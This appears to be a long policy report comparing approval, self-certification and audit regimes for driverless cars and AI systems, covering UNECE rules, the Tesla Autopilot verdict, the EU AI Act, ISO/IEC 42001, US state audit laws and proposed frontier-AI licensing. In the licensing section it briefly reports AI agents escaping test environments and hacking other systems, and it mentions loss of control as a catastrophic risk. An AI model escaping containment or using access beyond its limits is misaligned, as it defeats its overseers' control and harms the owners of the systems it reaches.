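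The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must submit a safety case and show that it has a safety management system. The vehicle must record safety data and, as UN News (2026) reports, drive at least as well as a competent human. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) says the regulation will bind every party that does not object or opt out, and the Department for Transport expects it to take effect in early 2027. Each country's own law will still determine who pays after a crash.

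Tesla's system, sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", falls under different rules because a driver must watch it constantly. In April 2026 the RDW approved it for use in the Netherlands. The approval relied partly on an EU exemption for new technology, which lets other member states choose whether to accept the Dutch decision. The RDW approved the system as driver assistance, so an owner who lets the car steer is still its driver and responsible for it.

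Tesla has since renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026), the new name and a revised UN regulation on driver assistance could together lead to wider approval in the EU and Britain. The old name would have conflicted with British marketing rules anyway. From 7 January 2027, sellers may not use terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" when marketing vehicles to British consumers unless the government has listed or authorised the vehicle, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

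### American manufacturers certify themselves

Under a 1966 law, manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval. No official has to examine a new model before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards cover things like brakes and crash protection, but not how well software drives. A developer can therefore sell an automated driving system without asking the agency if the vehicle meets those standards. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption, and each manufacturer can normally sell only 2,500 exempted vehicles a year.

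This gets new technology to buyers quickly, and recalls give the agency real power. But a recall comes after people have used the product, sometimes long after. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had found that Autopilot, the older driver-assistance system Tesla had sold since 2015, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

States fill part of the gap, and California requires much more than other states do. Its motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and a second agency decides whether the company may carry passengers. Applicants must show that they can pay $5 million in damages. The state can withdraw permits, and it suspended those of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a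 driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

Congress has debated a national law since 2017 but has not enacted one. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that year, but the Senate did not. A House subcommittee approved a new version in February 2026. It would require developers to prepare a safety case, which is a written argument that the vehicle is safe, but they would not need an official to agree with it before selling. The bill would also raise the limit on exempted vehicles to 90,000 a year and restrict what the states may regulate.

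### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car crossed a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

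Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in a federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the driver caused it by speeding and not looking at the road.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

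Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the victims' losses. McGee was responsible for the other $86 million, which hardly any private driver could pay.

No authority had decided in advance which roads Autopilot was safe for, or how closely it had to watch the driver. The jury had to consider both questions six years after the crash, and it assigned percentages of fault without giving reasons. Because there was no federal standard for such systems, Tesla also lacked a pre-emption defence like the one that succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda*. Other developers can learn from the verdict that they may have to pay damages, but not what design would have avoided liability. Juries have also reached different results. In 2023 a Californian jury found for Tesla over a different fatal crash that the victims blamed on Autopilot.

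Autopilot could not have received British authorisation, because its driver has to pay attention, so the rules authorisation sets on where a feature may be used would not have applied to it. In Britain McGee would have been an ordinary careless driver with no immunity. For systems like his, protection comes from type approval and limits on marketing.

### One crash under two regimes

In a similar hypothetical crash, a man looks down at his phone while his car drives itself, and the car runs a stop sign and injures a pedestrian. Her losses are £3 million or $3 million. If the feature is driver assistance, the example assumes that a court would put two-thirds of the fault on him and one-third on the developer, and that in Florida he has $100,000 of insurance and no other money. If the feature is authorised, he was entitled to look away. The British columns assume that the 2024 Act is fully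 in force.

| | Britain, authorised feature | Britain, driver assistance | Florida, driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pedestrian must prove | That the car caused the crash while driving itself | That the driver was careless | That the driver was careless and the product defective |
| Who pays her | The car's insurer, £3 million | The driver's insurer, £3 million | The developer, $1 million; the driver's insurer, $100,000 |
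| Who bears the cost in the end | The developer, if the insurer can prove it liable; otherwise the insurer | The insurer, £2 million; the developer, £1 million if the insurer can prove its share | The pedestrian bears $1.9 million |
| Can the state prosecute the man for how the car drove? | No | Yes | Yes |

The pedestrian does far better in Britain, mainly because British motor policies must cover injuries to other people without limit. She therefore gets her £3 million in both British cases. Authorisation makes more difference here to the man, who escapes prosecution because of it.

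Authorisation matters more to her if the man was not careless. Suppose he was watching the road and the car swerved too suddenly for him to react. With driver assistance, in either country, she has no negligent driver to claim against, so she has to prove that the developer sold a defective product or was itself negligent. If she fails, she gets nothing. With an authorised feature in Britain, the insurer pays her anyway and takes over the dispute with the developer.

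A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to share the fault. In Britain its insurer would again pay first, and the regulator would investigate both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator. In California the pedestrian would claim against the company that runs the taxi, which must be able to pay at least $5 million. The company could probably pay her $3 million if she won or it settled. Unlike the British pedestrian, she may have to prove that the software was defective or that the company was negligent.

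## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for every AI system that it classes as "high-risk", but for most of the uses on its list the developer carries out the assessment. A company that sells software for sorting job applicants, for example, will be able to assess its own product, whereas in Britain a car will need the government's authorisation before it may drive itself. Outside certifiers will assess some biometric systems, along with products such as medical devices, most of which already needed a certifier.

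None of these duties is compulsory yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Official Journal dates 8 July 2026, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The lawmakers said they did this because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and certifiers that the scheme depends on.

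A system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A developer that lawfully sells a single copy of a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without an assessment, unless the tool is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. Few software companies go that long without significantly changing a design, but some may try to sell a first copy before the deadline.

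### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The developer first judges whether its system is high-risk. A system can qualify because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and remote biometric identification as examples.

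A system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common layout. The developer must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and show the reasons to any authority that asks. The 2026 amendments dropped a requirement to publish a short summary of these reasons. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants stays high-risk.

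A system can also qualify through product law if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself such a product, and EU law requires an outside assessment of that product. The stroke software qualifies because the medical device rules already require a notified body to examine it.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on older laws. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, but the gap they describe is real. Most of the product laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters seldom considered AI. A product that was safe enough to need no outside check stays outside the high-risk rules even after someone adds an AI safety component. Most custom-made medical devices, including some in the riskier classes, are also outside these rules because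 medical device law exempts them from outside assessment. The 2026 amendments did not close this gap. The arrangement does spare manufacturers from having the same product assessed twice, which was the Commission's purpose from the start.

Cars and aircraft follow their own approval laws, which the EU will amend to reflect the AI Act's requirements. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group.

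### The developer's own file

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. It first identifies how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use or through foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. It reduces the risks it can, tests the tool against limits set beforehand, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The company must also meet requirements on training data, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

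The company puts the evidence in a technical file, which describes the design, the data, the tests and the tool's known limits. Small companies may use a simplified version of the file. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing its products, handling data and monitoring the products after sale.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the short procedure for developers that assess themselves. The developer verifies that its quality management meets the Act, checks its technical file against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the developer does this once, and that Annex VI has no equivalent of the repeat inspections a notified body would make.

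The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. By signing, it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles, and enters the tool in a mostly public EU database, after which it may sell the tool. If a notified body took part in the assessment, that body's identification number must follow the marking. An informed buyer can therefore tell whether a notified body was involved, but most buyers probably can't. Jacobs and colleagues warn developers that the marking is also no defence against a product liability claim.

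The AI Act provides two of the safeguards that Carnahan and Phelps associate with self-declaration. Developers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can order a product withdrawn from the market. But authorities can use these powers only if someone notices the problem, and rejected applicants seldom learn that software ranked them, let alone that it ranked them unfairly.

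### When an outsider must take part

The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the rules for choosing a procedure, but the 2026 regulation has since replaced its paragraph on regulated products. The table combines the two texts.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics, such as recruitment, exams or credit scoring | The developer |
| Biometric system whose developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
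| Biometric system for which standards are missing, or whose developer has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Regulated product, such as stroke software | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

If the Commission has listed a standard with a restriction, a biometric developer needs the notified body only for the restricted part. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. The Commission will carry out any outside assessment of systems under its direct supervision, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It will then supervise, and may fine, developers whose products it has assessed. This concentrates expertise, but the Commission may be slow to find fault with a system it has passed.

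A notified body following Annex VII examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests, or run its own if the developer's are unsatisfactory. If it still cannot determine whether the system conforms, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. After issuing a certificate, the body audits the developer periodically and may test the system again.

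For regulated products, the original Act required an examination of the technical file but not always of the developer's quality management. The Commission proposed requiring an examination of quality management but not always of the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some certifiers could then approve a company's procedures without testing its AI system. The final text requires both examinations and adds continuing surveillance.

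A certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not correct it in time, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. A self-declared system has no certificate to expire, and its developer must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification.

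The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other listed uses without a new Act. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the extra assessments.

### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Each member state has a notifying authority that designates and supervises certifiers. A certifier applies to the authority to be designated for particular kinds of system, which it identifies with codes that the 2026 regulation added to the Act. To assess stroke software, for example, it would need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images. It normally attaches an accreditation certificate as proof of competence.

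*Article 31* of the EU AI Act lists what the authority must check about a certifier. The certifier has to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The certifier and its responsible staff may not help design or market high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The certifier must always have enough people who understand the relevant types of AI and data, and it must carry liability insurance.

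If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it is not. Other member states need this power because a certificate issued in one country gives a system access to the whole EU market. Afterwards, the authority monitors the certifier and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about its competence.

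These requirements have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*, but certifiers have been slow to complete the process. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later BSI (2026), its British rival, announced a temporary accreditation for the same three types of system. Neither announcement mentions designation by a member state, which a certifier needs before it can act as a notified body.

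Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that designation cannot begin until the EU and member states adopt further rules, perhaps in early 2027. Very few bodies, if any, therefore appear to have been designated for AI so far. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies.

Certifiers that already hold a designation under a product law can assess the AI requirements in the meantime if an authority has checked their independence and competence against the AI Act. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether a certifier that has applied by then can continue these assessments while it waits for a decision. The article sets only the deadline, but the regulation's preamble describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the preamble is right, a certifier still waiting would lose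 the power about six months before medical devices have to meet the AI requirements.

### What a harmonised standard does

The Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative and accuracy to be appropriate, but developers need more precise criteria to test against. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write technical standards for this purpose at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

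This "presumption of conformity" saves the developer from justifying each of its methods. The developer may comply in another way, but must then show that its approach is good enough. An authority can still rebut the presumption by proving that a system that follows the standard breaks the law. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" that create the same presumption.

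CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard written for the AI Act in July 2026. EN 18286 covers quality management, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, and it was still the only harmonised standard for the Act that month.

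A recruitment company can use EN 18286 to show that its procedures comply with the Act, but not that its training data are representative or its rankings accurate. It can still assess itself, because its right to do so does not depend on standards. A biometric developer, by contrast, can avoid a notified body only by applying standards that cover the system requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 does not cover them. If the duties applied today, the developer would need an assessment from a notified body when few or none exist. This is a strong argument for the postponement, but also a reason to doubt the new dates. If designations begin only in early 2027, biometric developers will have less than a year to find a notified body and complete an assessment.

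### A recruitment tool and a stadium camera

Suppose two developers each plan to launch a new product in January 2028. One product is a tool that ranks job applications. The other compares the faces of football supporters entering a stadium with photographs of people the club has banned, in a country where data protection law allows this.

| | Recruitment tool | Stadium system |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Employment | Remote biometric identification |
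| Who assesses it if standards are incomplete | The developer | A notified body |
| Who assesses it if the developer fully applies complete standards | The developer | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Certificate | None | Up to four years, if a notified body assesses it |
| Marking | CE | CE, plus the notified body's number if one took part |
| Who checks it after sale | A public authority | A public authority, and the notified body if one took part |

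If 40,000 supporters attend a match and the club has banned 500 people, the stadium system makes 20 million comparisons. It raises about 200 false alarms if one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match, and about two if the rate is one in ten million. A notified body can check which rate is closer to the true one by testing the system in winter evening light on faces the developer has never seen.

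Suppose the recruitment tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. Among 10,000 such women, 600 fewer are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate. The Act does not require a third party to check for this difference before the tool goes on sale.

The Act therefore reserves the outside check for the error that is easier to notice. A supporter whom a steward wrongly stops at the gate knows that something went wrong, and 200 false alarms a match will soon become a problem for the club. None of the 600 women can tell from her rejection letter that the tool treated her unfairly. Lawmakers had other reasons to be stricter with the stadium system. Remote identification scans everyone who walks past, and a mistake can lead to detention. There are also likely to be far more recruitment tools than notified bodies could handle at first. But a shortage of certifiers justifies self-assessment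 only while the shortage lasts, and the Commission has the power to revisit whether to allow it.

### Who writes the standards

Some critics object that developers help write the standards they then use to assess themselves. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which are far less accountable to the public than legislatures are. Companies can pay experts to sit on committees for years, which few charities can afford. The objection is more serious for biometric systems, because a complete set of standards both defines what counts as passing and frees developers from the duty to hire an outside examiner.

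Defenders of the system can point out that industry does not write the standards alone. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The national standards organisations vote on the final text, so neither ANEC nor any company has a vote. The Commission decides whether to list a standard and can restrict what it covers, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object. Companies also know things that officials don't, and a committee without engineers might demand a test that nobody can run.

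This reply is convincing for questions of method, such as how to photograph the test faces or how to count a false match. It is less convincing on how many false matches a crowd should have to accept, because engineers have no special authority to decide that. A committee can avoid the question by telling each developer to set its own limit and keep to it. The recruitment tool in the example, which shortlists women at 80% of the men's rate, would pass if its developer had set a minimum of 75% and fail if it had set 90%. A quality management standard such as EN 18286 can require the developer to record its limit and test against it, but somebody else would have to decide whether 75% was fair.

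## Voluntary certificates, independent audits and proposed licences

EN 18286 helps companies comply with EU law, while ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for companies anywhere that want a voluntary certificate. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Developers and deployers can both use it, so the company that built the stroke software and the hospital that bought it could each hold a certificate, though neither certificate would show how many strokes the program misses.

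### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The organisation first decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It then writes an AI policy, gives named people authority to carry it out, and assesses the risks of its AI systems, including their possible effects on individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

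A certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether people follow the documents. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

Like EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the organisation to set its own limits for acceptable risk. If the stroke developer's procedure requires a manager to review the program's sensitivity in the smaller arteries before each release, she can decide that 70% is good enough and approve the release. The certifier may ask how she reached her decision, but the standard sets no minimum sensitivity.

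The certificate still has some value because, like prior approval, the procedure makes the developer measure a risk it might otherwise have overlooked. But a buyer who wants to know whether the program works needs the test results, and should also check which parts of the company the certificate covers.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. An accreditation body can use it to check a certifier, and the certifier checks the developer's procedures, but only the developer has to test the software itself.

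### State laws on AI auditors

Three American states passed laws on outside auditors of AI in 2026. Only the Illinois law forces anyone to undergo an audit.

| State | Who must undergo an audit | What the auditor examines | Who may do the audit | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813, AB 1405) | Nobody, under these two laws | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | From 2029, only auditors on a state register | The audited company |
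| Illinois (SB 315) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, and internal controls | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Nobody | Nothing yet, since the law only orders a study | Not decided | Not applicable |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both Californian laws on 9 September. The "new audit requirements" reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) apply to auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law creates the title "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It does not require anyone to hire an auditor as a condition of developing or using AI. The state's Government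 Operations Agency must publish the criteria for earning the title, and the procedures for revoking it, by 1 January 2028.

Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The state therefore assesses verifiers, who choose their own tests. Two verifiers could examine the same chatbot, one with 500 questions about self-harm and the other with 500 about fraud, and reach opposite conclusions without either losing its title. An earlier draft would have avoided this inconsistency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes a commission that would have written minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones. Legislators removed the commission and its standards before the bill passed. They had earlier removed a liability shield for developers whose products held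 a certificate.

The weaker version is defensible because nobody yet knows which tests best predict harm, and a commission might have picked poor ones and been slow to replace them. But without a common test, customers cannot easily compare two verifiers' results, and a developer can look for the verifier whose questions suit its product.

The companion law applies to auditors who check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public register. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

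The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gap in access. This would help with the expectation gap if customers could read the report, but the law only requires the auditor to give it to the audited company. The public register will list the auditor and the standards it applies, but not its findings.

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

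Illinois's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control.

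Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an outside auditor must check every year from 2028 whether the developer has complied with the section that covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models and statements about risk. The duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer met it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations.

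The framework also lets the developer set the most important number, the threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards. Suppose a developer requires them if a model helps untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory step in more than 30% of trials. The model does so in 25%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the trials and kept to its limit, but the law does not address whether the limit should have been 10%. The Illinois law therefore has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, although its audit is mandatory and outsiders can read much of the result.

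Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a copy and a summary, and send a copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

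The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands.

The penalties are small. Levi and colleagues report that only the attorney general can pursue them, and that the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. The summary of *IL SB0315* (2026) on LegiScan, a bill tracker, adds that the law gives private individuals no new right to sue. The House passed the bill 110 to 0.

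The revenue threshold is also questionable. It spares small companies the cost of an audit, but it exempts a developer with $100 million in revenue even if its model is as dangerous as a larger company's. By Shavell's reasoning, that developer needs an outside check more than the larger company does, because it could pay for less of any harm it caused.

### Virginia's study

As introduced, Virginia's bill would have let verifiers apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to *HB797* (2026), a page on the public-affairs site VPAP. The law that passed instead required a legislative commission to examine whether such a scheme is feasible and report by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, and what the scheme would cost. If it recommended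 a scheme, it also had to examine whether a state agency could license the verifiers.

The study is broader than Illinois's audit. It concerns verifiers who would assess AI against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, and the injuries could include harm to one patient whose stroke was missed. Fathom (2026), an organisation that also sponsored SB 813, reports that the measure passed the two chambers by 84–14 and 40–0. Those votes show support for studying the idea, which is a much smaller commitment than carrying it out. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Californian and Illinois laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

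### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors sooner than any state requires. Their heads and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House is considering whether to make the terms binding.

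The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards on internal controls.

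The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor can use January to learn how a company works, but it cannot judge whether the company meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. Faisal also notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord could eventually reduce duplicate work. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, provided the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The accord is none of these, but if the federal government turned it into guidance with equally strict terms, one audit might satisfy both that guidance and the Illinois law.

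### Who inside the company answers for the risk

An external auditor needs someone inside the company to answer its questions and act on its findings. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, deals with this in Measure 8.1. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 8.1 asks them to define four roles for managing "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A company can fill them as follows:

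- **Oversight:** a committee of the board supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates, and lead the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and watches how well they do it.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

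Under this arrangement, the executive who monitors the risks cannot also run the business that creates them. Suppose the head of product wants to launch a model on Friday, but the safety tests need another week. If she also monitors the risks, nobody else has the job of objecting. A separate chief risk officer can take the disagreement to the board committee, and the internal auditor can later check what the committee did about it.

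The roles make it easier to find out who knew of a risk and accepted it, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Another part of the code commits developers to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so the company still decides.

### Bills that would let the government block a release

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government overrule that decision. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

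| Proposal | What triggers government action | Distinctive powers or limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A model that the government considers dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Every planned release of an advanced model | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | A dangerous model, or capabilities that grow too fast | Government evaluators work inside companies; the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

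The MONITOR Act is closest to FDA-style approval. Approval differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose developers want to release 25 advanced models in a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine ten. If each release needs approval, the other 15 must wait, even if they are safe. If the regulator only has the power to block, developers can release those 15 without an examination, and some may be unsafe.

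Because the FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, the regulator can respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance. But its decisions are also harder to predict and perhaps easier to challenge, since a developer cannot check its model against a written limit before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the best view of a model before release, because evaluators inside the company could see failed tests as well as final results. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

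Some of the companies want rules of this kind. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

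Anthropic's accompanying framework would also give evaluators more to do than Illinois does. An Illinois auditor can approve a company that followed a bad framework perfectly. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would have to publish their view of whether the company had judged the level of risk correctly.

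### A licence before training

*Certified Safe* sets out in more detail how approval of frontier models might work. It adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and it begins before the model exists:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computation applies for permission to train. It describes the model, predicts how capable the model will become, and shows that its safety and security measures are in place.
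2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that states how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue afterwards.

Requiring permission to train addresses a weakness of approval at release, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A regulator that first saw the models just before release would have been too late to prevent this. Permission to train would at least have let it inspect the security measures before training began, though *Certified Safe*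 lists unapproved use inside the company among its five main challenges.

The proposal argues that frontier AI is suited to regulatory approval because few companies can afford to train the largest models and they all build them in roughly the same way. The first argument may weaken over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need an eighth of that in three years. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as dangerous as those it once covered. The regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then have to examine many more developers, including some with harmless models.

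*Certified Safe* also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the proposal appeared in 2024. The figure makes that record look a little better than it is, because it excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. It also predates the collision over Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. American flying is still very safe, but the FAA's requirements draw on decades of accident investigations, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI.

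### Doubts about an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They give four reasons for doubting that a simple version would suit frontier AI.

First, the product is hard to define. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same compound, but a developer can change what a model can do by giving it new tools or further training. Second, nobody can list all the harms a frontier model might cause or estimate their probabilities. No trial can count the attacks that future criminals will plan with a chatbot's help in the way a drug trial can count heart attacks among patients who did and did not take the drug.

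They also point out that a drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, whereas a model can injure people who have never used it, and thieves can copy it. Finally, different companies may build, adapt and run one system, so a licence for the first company may not control what the last one does.

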